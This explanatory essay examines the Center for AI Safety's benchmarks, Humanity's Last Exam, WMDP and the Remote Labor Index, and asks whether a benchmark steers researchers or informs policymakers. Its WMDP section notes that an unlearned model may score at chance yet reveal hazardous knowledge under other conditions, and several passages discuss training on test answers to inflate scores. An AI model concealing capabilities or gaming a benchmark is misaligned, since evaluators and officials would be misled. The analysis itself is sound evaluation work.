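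This may well have affected how Hendrycks thought about academics, since he and Woodside had noticed in 2022 that progress on language depended more on larger models than progress on images did. But HLE's makers didn't give it as a reason in the call for questions or in the *Nature* paper. If the explanation were right, CAIS would also have lost interest in academic researchers, but it still provides computing for other people's safety projects. Many safety questions can be studied without training a leading model. A doctoral student can test a company's finished model for lying by sending it questions, or study unlearning on a smaller model that anyone can download.

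Academics' loss of access to computing better explains why HLE was a poor tool for steering them than why its makers mentioned policymakers. Most academics can't compete on the exam, but they can study it, and many have. Economist Writing Every Day counted 91 citations of the HLE paper by 10 July 2025, and researchers who audited the exam's answers found mistakes that its makers had missed. A citation may mean only that someone used the exam to test a model, but it still shows that researchers remained an audience.

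### How well each part of the claim holds up

The earlier benchmarks were mostly addressed to researchers. Hendrycks said so in 2022 and 2023, and he based his advice about metrics on what researchers will adopt. He wanted to influence researchers at companies as well as in academia. WMDP is an exception, since the same set of questions served both researchers and people assessing national security risks. Companies also ended up quoting MMLU scores to shareholders, so even the earlier benchmarks had an audience outside research.

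HLE's makers intended it to inform policymakers. They said so from the first version of the paper, and two of them published a strategy for governments within weeks. But they also named scientists and the public as audiences, and they left out the comparison with humans that officials would have found most useful. Policymakers have made little use of HLE. Reports for officials have mentioned the scores, and CAISI has given them a small weight in a broader estimate. Developers have publicized the scores to a much larger audience.

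The evidence suggests that informing policymakers did not replace steering researchers. CAIS added a kind of benchmark whose scores are meant for a wider readership, but it kept making safety benchmarks for researchers. It published MASK shortly after HLE, and CheatBench more than a year and a half later. The *Nature* version of the HLE paper also includes an aim of steering researchers that the original lacked. CAIS could still have moved money or senior staff from safety benchmarks to capability tests, which a list of publications wouldn't show.

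## What is gained and lost when a benchmark informs instead of steers

CAIS kept building safety benchmarks after HLE, but safety and capability benchmarks compete for the same people. Long Phan and Alice Gatti, who are listed first on the HLE paper, had both worked on WMDP. Gatti then helped lead the Remote Labor Index (RLI), which tests whether AI agents can complete paid freelance projects. A month this team spends on a capability test can't go to a test of honesty or of resistance to attack. Whether capability tests are a good use of a safety organisation's time depends on what people do with the scores.

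### What readers outside research gain

Most people who have to form a view of AI can't test a leading model systematically. In the RLI tests in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the spending limit for one model was $150 per project, or $36,000 for all 240, before anyone judged its work. HLE is much cheaper to run. If a model writes 16,000 word fragments for each of the 2,500 questions, at an illustrative price of $25 per million fragments, the run costs $1,000. But someone still has to set it up and check it. With a published score, a committee's staff or a journalist can skip that work, and people who disagree about AI can argue over the same figure.

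The gain is smaller for governments with their own evaluators, such as those of the United States and Britain. It is also smaller than the phrase "common reference point" suggests, because people quote scores from different versions of the exam as if they came from the same version.

HLE also made progress visible when older tests no longer could. A reader who followed only MMLU in 2025 would have seen scores creep up from just above 90%. On HLE, the best score on the makers' leaderboard tripled between the launch and August. Other hard tests, such as FrontierMath, rose over the same period, so HLE wasn't the only evidence. What it added was breadth, since a rise on FrontierMath could come entirely from better mathematics. (Mathematics has such a large share of HLE that a reader still needs the results by subject to rule this out.)

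A third argument is that HLE can correct exaggerated claims about AI. The rise in scores over the seven months after January 2025 counted against the claim that models had stopped improving. HLE was much less useful against the opposite claim, that models were already superhuman, because of its difficulty filter. Someone who thought o1 was better at chemistry than most chemists could fairly reply that the organisers had picked the chemistry questions it got wrong. The rise in HLE scores is therefore better evidence than their starting level.

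### What a general exam can't do for safety

More knowledge or better reasoning raises a model's HLE score but doesn't make the model more honest or harder to misuse. A doctoral student who finds a way to add ten points has made a model more capable without producing a new safety method. A student who works on MASK, CAIS's test of lying, may develop a method that others can use to make models safer.

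HLE also measures calibration, a safety problem that researchers could work on without making models more knowledgeable. Models with almost the same accuracy can differ widely in calibration. But accuracy is the headline number, and few launch announcements mention calibration.

The better defence of HLE is that it could improve safety indirectly, without giving researchers anything to solve, if its scores led a government to pay for evaluators or prepare for dangerous models. So far no publicly known decision has depended on an HLE score, although general awareness that AI is improving quickly may have influenced officials in ways that nobody recorded.

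### Training towards the test

In their 2022 Pragmatic AI Safety posts, Hendrycks and Woodside asked safety researchers to minimize capabilities externalities by leaving general capabilities to the rest of the field, and to show by measurement that their own work didn't advance them. Publishing an exam doesn't itself make any model more capable, but it could speed up progress if developers train towards it, that training improves their models at more than the exam, and they wouldn't have made the same progress without it.

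Some researchers use HLE to choose training data. *AgentFrontier* (2025) generates practice tasks slightly beyond what a model can manage alone. To show that the tasks work, it trains versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 models on several competing datasets and compares their results on HLE's text-only questions, subject by subject. The dataset that produces the highest HLE score looks like the best one to use, so HLE is steering research here, but towards capability.

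This is different from training on HLE's own answers, which would raise the score without improving much else. It doesn't show what the largest American developers do, because they publish little about their training data. They quote HLE when they launch models, so they presumably watch it during development, but watching a score steers development less than training for it does.

Whether such training carries over probably depends on the questions. Practice on hard mathematics may help a model with physics or programming, but learning facts like how many tendons attach to a bone in a hummingbird's tail probably won't.

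The usual reply is that developers would have built hard tests anyway. There is good evidence for this, since Musk was asking for harder questions before HLE existed, and OpenAI had already paid for FrontierMath. How much an exam can speed up progress also depends on how soon a substitute would have appeared. Suppose HLE gave a developer a suitable test three months early, and having it made progress on the relevant abilities 5% faster. That progress would have come four or five days sooner. The three months and the 5% are invented, but a much larger effect would require a longer wait for a substitute or a surprisingly useful exam.

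The reply works less well for smaller teams, which can't spend $500,000 on questions but can use HLE for free. CAIS also isn't known to have published an estimate of HLE's effect on capabilities, although its founder had asked other researchers to measure their own work's effect. Phan and colleagues write in the HLE paper that future models should "do better in terms of accuracy", which is hard to reconcile with advice to leave capabilities to others, even if the sentence didn't influence developers.

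### Misreading in both directions

RLI shows how a low score can be taken as reassurance. At its launch in October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects to a professional standard. *Beyond the Hype*, a post from the United Nations University, reported the figure correctly and concluded that "the robots aren't quite ready for their close-up". Less than a year later, in July 2026, the best rate was about six times as high, and any reader who had put off thinking about automation because of the first figure was relying on one that was badly out of date.

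Specialists can be out of date too. In mid-November 2026, Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* still described scores on the benchmark as in the low single digits, months after the leaderboards it draws on showed much higher scores.

Musk overstated what Grok 4's HLE result showed. When xAI launched the model in July 2025 and promoted the result, he said that on academic questions it was "better than PhD level in every subject, no exceptions". HLE has no scores for people with doctorates, and even by xAI's preferred figure, 44.4%, Grok 4 failed to answer more than half the questions correctly. Musk did add that the model might lack common sense and had not yet discovered any new physics, so he wasn't claiming that it could do everything a scientist can, but readers of the headline claim could easily have missed that distinction.

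The Center for AI Policy's comparison with college students, most of whom wouldn't understand HLE's questions, can mislead in a similar way. A reader may assume that a model that answers these questions can do whatever a student can, but models still fail simple visual tasks.

Without HLE, people would misread some other benchmark score. In 2025 that would likely have been MMLU, where leading models already scored above the estimate for human experts, making it even easier to conclude that they were superhuman. It is fairer to criticize HLE for lacking a human baseline, which would have made Musk's claim easy to check. Hendrycks made matters worse by suggesting that a score of 50% meant matching humans.

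### Who runs the test

Scale AI sells training data to the companies whose models it ranks. In April 2025 it also released a product that tests models against benchmarks and shows where more training data would help. A benchmark on which models do badly is good advertising for this business. Meta, which owns 49% of Scale, competes with the other developers on the leaderboard.

No public evidence shows that Scale has favoured Meta, whose stake carries no voting rights. HLE's grading leaves little room for favouritism, because each answer either matches the key or doesn't. Scale has more freedom in deciding which models to test, when to test them and with what settings. It has even more freedom on RLI, where its staff organise people to judge whether a client would accept a piece of work.

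CAIS has the opposite interest, because it campaigns about the dangers of AI and rising scores support its message. Its public engagement team now uses RLI in that work. Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* introduces a tool that estimates lost wages per person in each American state and presents the result as a shareable card. It cites RLI as the main evidence on what AI can automate. But CAIS also published RLI's first result, 2.5%, and said that AI systems were "far from capable" of doing the range of remote work. It could have waited for a higher score, which suggests that it did not want only alarming numbers.

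FrontierMath shows what can go wrong when a developer's role is hidden. Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024 but disclosed OpenAI's funding only in December, when OpenAI reported that its model o3 had solved about 25% of the problems. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems hadn't known about the funding. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, under a verbal agreement not to train on them. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's founders, said that the contract had prevented earlier disclosure and that Epoch should have pushed harder for permission to tell contributors.

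None of this proves that OpenAI trained on the problems, but outsiders had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that it hadn't, and a rival company couldn't study the same material. The released version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. That lower score isn't evidence of cheating either, because Epoch used a newer selection of problems and OpenAI had probably given its model more computing power. But the difference does show why readers should prefer a score from someone other than the developer.

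Benchmark makers can hold back a private set, as Epoch did with some of FrontierMath's solutions. This protects against training on the answers but not against a generous test setup. Publishing the questions gives every developer the same access and allows outside audits. Zhai and colleagues, who checked all of HLE, now want to make that checking a permanent public process. A maker can get both benefits by publishing one set of questions and reporting scores on another, but HLE's makers still haven't put private-set results on the leaderboard. Given Scale's other business, it is important to know who can see the private questions, since leaked ones would be valuable training data.

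### A test closer to a decision

A labour minister deciding whether to fund retraining wants to know what work AI can take over, and HLE is a poor guide to that. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, tried to measure it with real work. They recruited 358 experienced freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, and bought 550 of their past projects for an average of $41 each. After removing projects that were incomplete or impossible to evaluate, and adding some from other sources, they had 240.

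Each project has a client's brief, the files needed to do the work and the professional's finished version. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone, and another wanted a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company that fit a recorded voiceover. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The averages are much higher, at 28.9 hours and about $633, because a few projects were very large.

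An AI agent receives the brief and the files. Human evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that three evaluators vote on each project, with an agreement rate of 94.4%. This rate is less impressive than it looks, because two evaluators who each passed a random 3% of projects would agree 94% of the time, since both would nearly always say no. A better check would be how often evaluators agree on the projects that at least one of them passed.

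The latest published results are from July 2026. The table shows each rate as a number of projects and adds the verdict of an automated judge that CAIS built to see whether it could replace the human evaluators.

| Agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus (October 2025) | 2.5% | 6 | Not reported |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 | Used to calibrate the judge |
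| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 | 18.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 | Not reported |

The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* and Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, gave Fable 5's rate as 16.1%. The difference doesn't matter, because with so few projects the 95% margin of error is about 4.6 points either way. Scale Labs publishes no margins for the automation rate. (All the rates correspond to whole numbers of projects out of 240, so they seem to include the ten public projects as well as the 230 private ones.)

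Better models probably account for much of the rise, but the test conditions changed too. At launch, agents could spend $30 per project. In July the limit was $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and a second agent criticised each piece of work so that the first could improve it. These changes are useful to an official who wants to know what the best available system can do, but they make the trend harder to extrapolate, since nobody has published a run of the 2025 models under the new conditions.

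The automated judge ranked the agents in nearly the right order but passed two to three times as many projects as people did. GPT-5.5's bathroom design shows why. Its picture of the room looked good, but an image generator had made it, and the actual 3D model was crude and untextured. To notice the difference, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right software and look around, which AI agents are still bad at. RLI therefore needs paid human experts for every new AI model, and it will always be slower and more expensive to update than HLE.

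RLI also doesn't fit METR's method of describing a model by the length of task it can complete. Agents were no less successful on RLI projects that had taken people longer. A model may make digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but it can fail to transcribe a short piece of music.

For a minister, money may matter more than the number of projects. Mazeika and colleagues calculate how much cheaper the whole set becomes if clients use AI wherever it succeeds and costs less. If $H_i$ is the professional's price for project $i$ and $A_i$ is the price of the cheapest successful AI version (infinite if every AI fails), the saving is

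$$1 - \frac{\sum_i \min(H_i, A_i)}{\sum_i H_i}.$$

If four projects cost $100, $100, $200 and $1,600, an agent that can do the two cheapest for $10 each automates half the projects but cuts the total cost by only 9%.

RLI still doesn't directly measure what the minister needs to know. Scale AI says it wants to help people "track AI's impact on jobs", but a 15.8% automation rate doesn't mean AI can do 15.8% of jobs. The projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and leave out work that involves talking to clients, such as tutoring. RLI also doesn't measure partial help. If an agent does most of a project and a freelancer could finish it in an hour, the project counts as a failure, even though the client may need to pay for far fewer hours.

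Evidence about jobs has to come from the labour market. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand for freelance services was shifting and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours. OpenAI has an obvious interest in that finding, and the study covers only one part of the market. But it measures what clients paid for, which no capability test can do.

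### Whether one benchmark can do both

WMDP is the best example of a benchmark that both steers researchers and informs policymakers, because officials can treat its score as a warning about hazardous knowledge, and researchers try to lower the same score through unlearning.

WMDP was still steering research more than two and a half years after Li and colleagues released it, when *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) used it to test a new unlearning method. The method uses the scientific papers supplied with the benchmark as material to forget and ordinary encyclopedia text as material to keep. On two small models, it resulted in lower scores on the biology and cyber questions than Li and colleagues' original method, and slightly higher scores on MMLU. A university group can do this kind of work without a company's computing budget. WMDP also avoids the main objection to HLE, since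 nobody can improve their WMDP results just by training a bigger model.

But when a benchmark succeeds at steering researchers, its score becomes harder for an official to interpret. WMDP's questions have four options, so a model that guesses gets about 25%. For an unaltered model, 25% suggests that it lacks the knowledge. After unlearning, the same score could mean that the knowledge is gone, or that the model has become bad at this kind of question and would reveal the knowledge under other conditions. An official would need different evidence, such as results from private questions in another format and from a serious attempt to recover the knowledge that unlearning was supposed to remove. Even then, knowledge is only part of what someone would need to cause harm.

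One benchmark can serve both researchers and policymakers if the people who use it to inform policy keep a separate test that researchers can't optimize for. The benchmark also has to measure something that researchers can make safer, and HLE doesn't meet this second condition.

Changing the scoring would move HLE a little in this direction without any new questions. Suppose a right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost one and "I don't know" earned nothing. A model that answered everything and got 55% right would score 10%. A second model that got 50% right, 10% wrong and declined the rest would score 40%. Developers would then have a reason to build models that decline questions they would otherwise get wrong, and an official would learn how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining. A more knowledgeable model would still tend to score higher, so HLE's makers would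 have to report separately how well each model judges when to decline.
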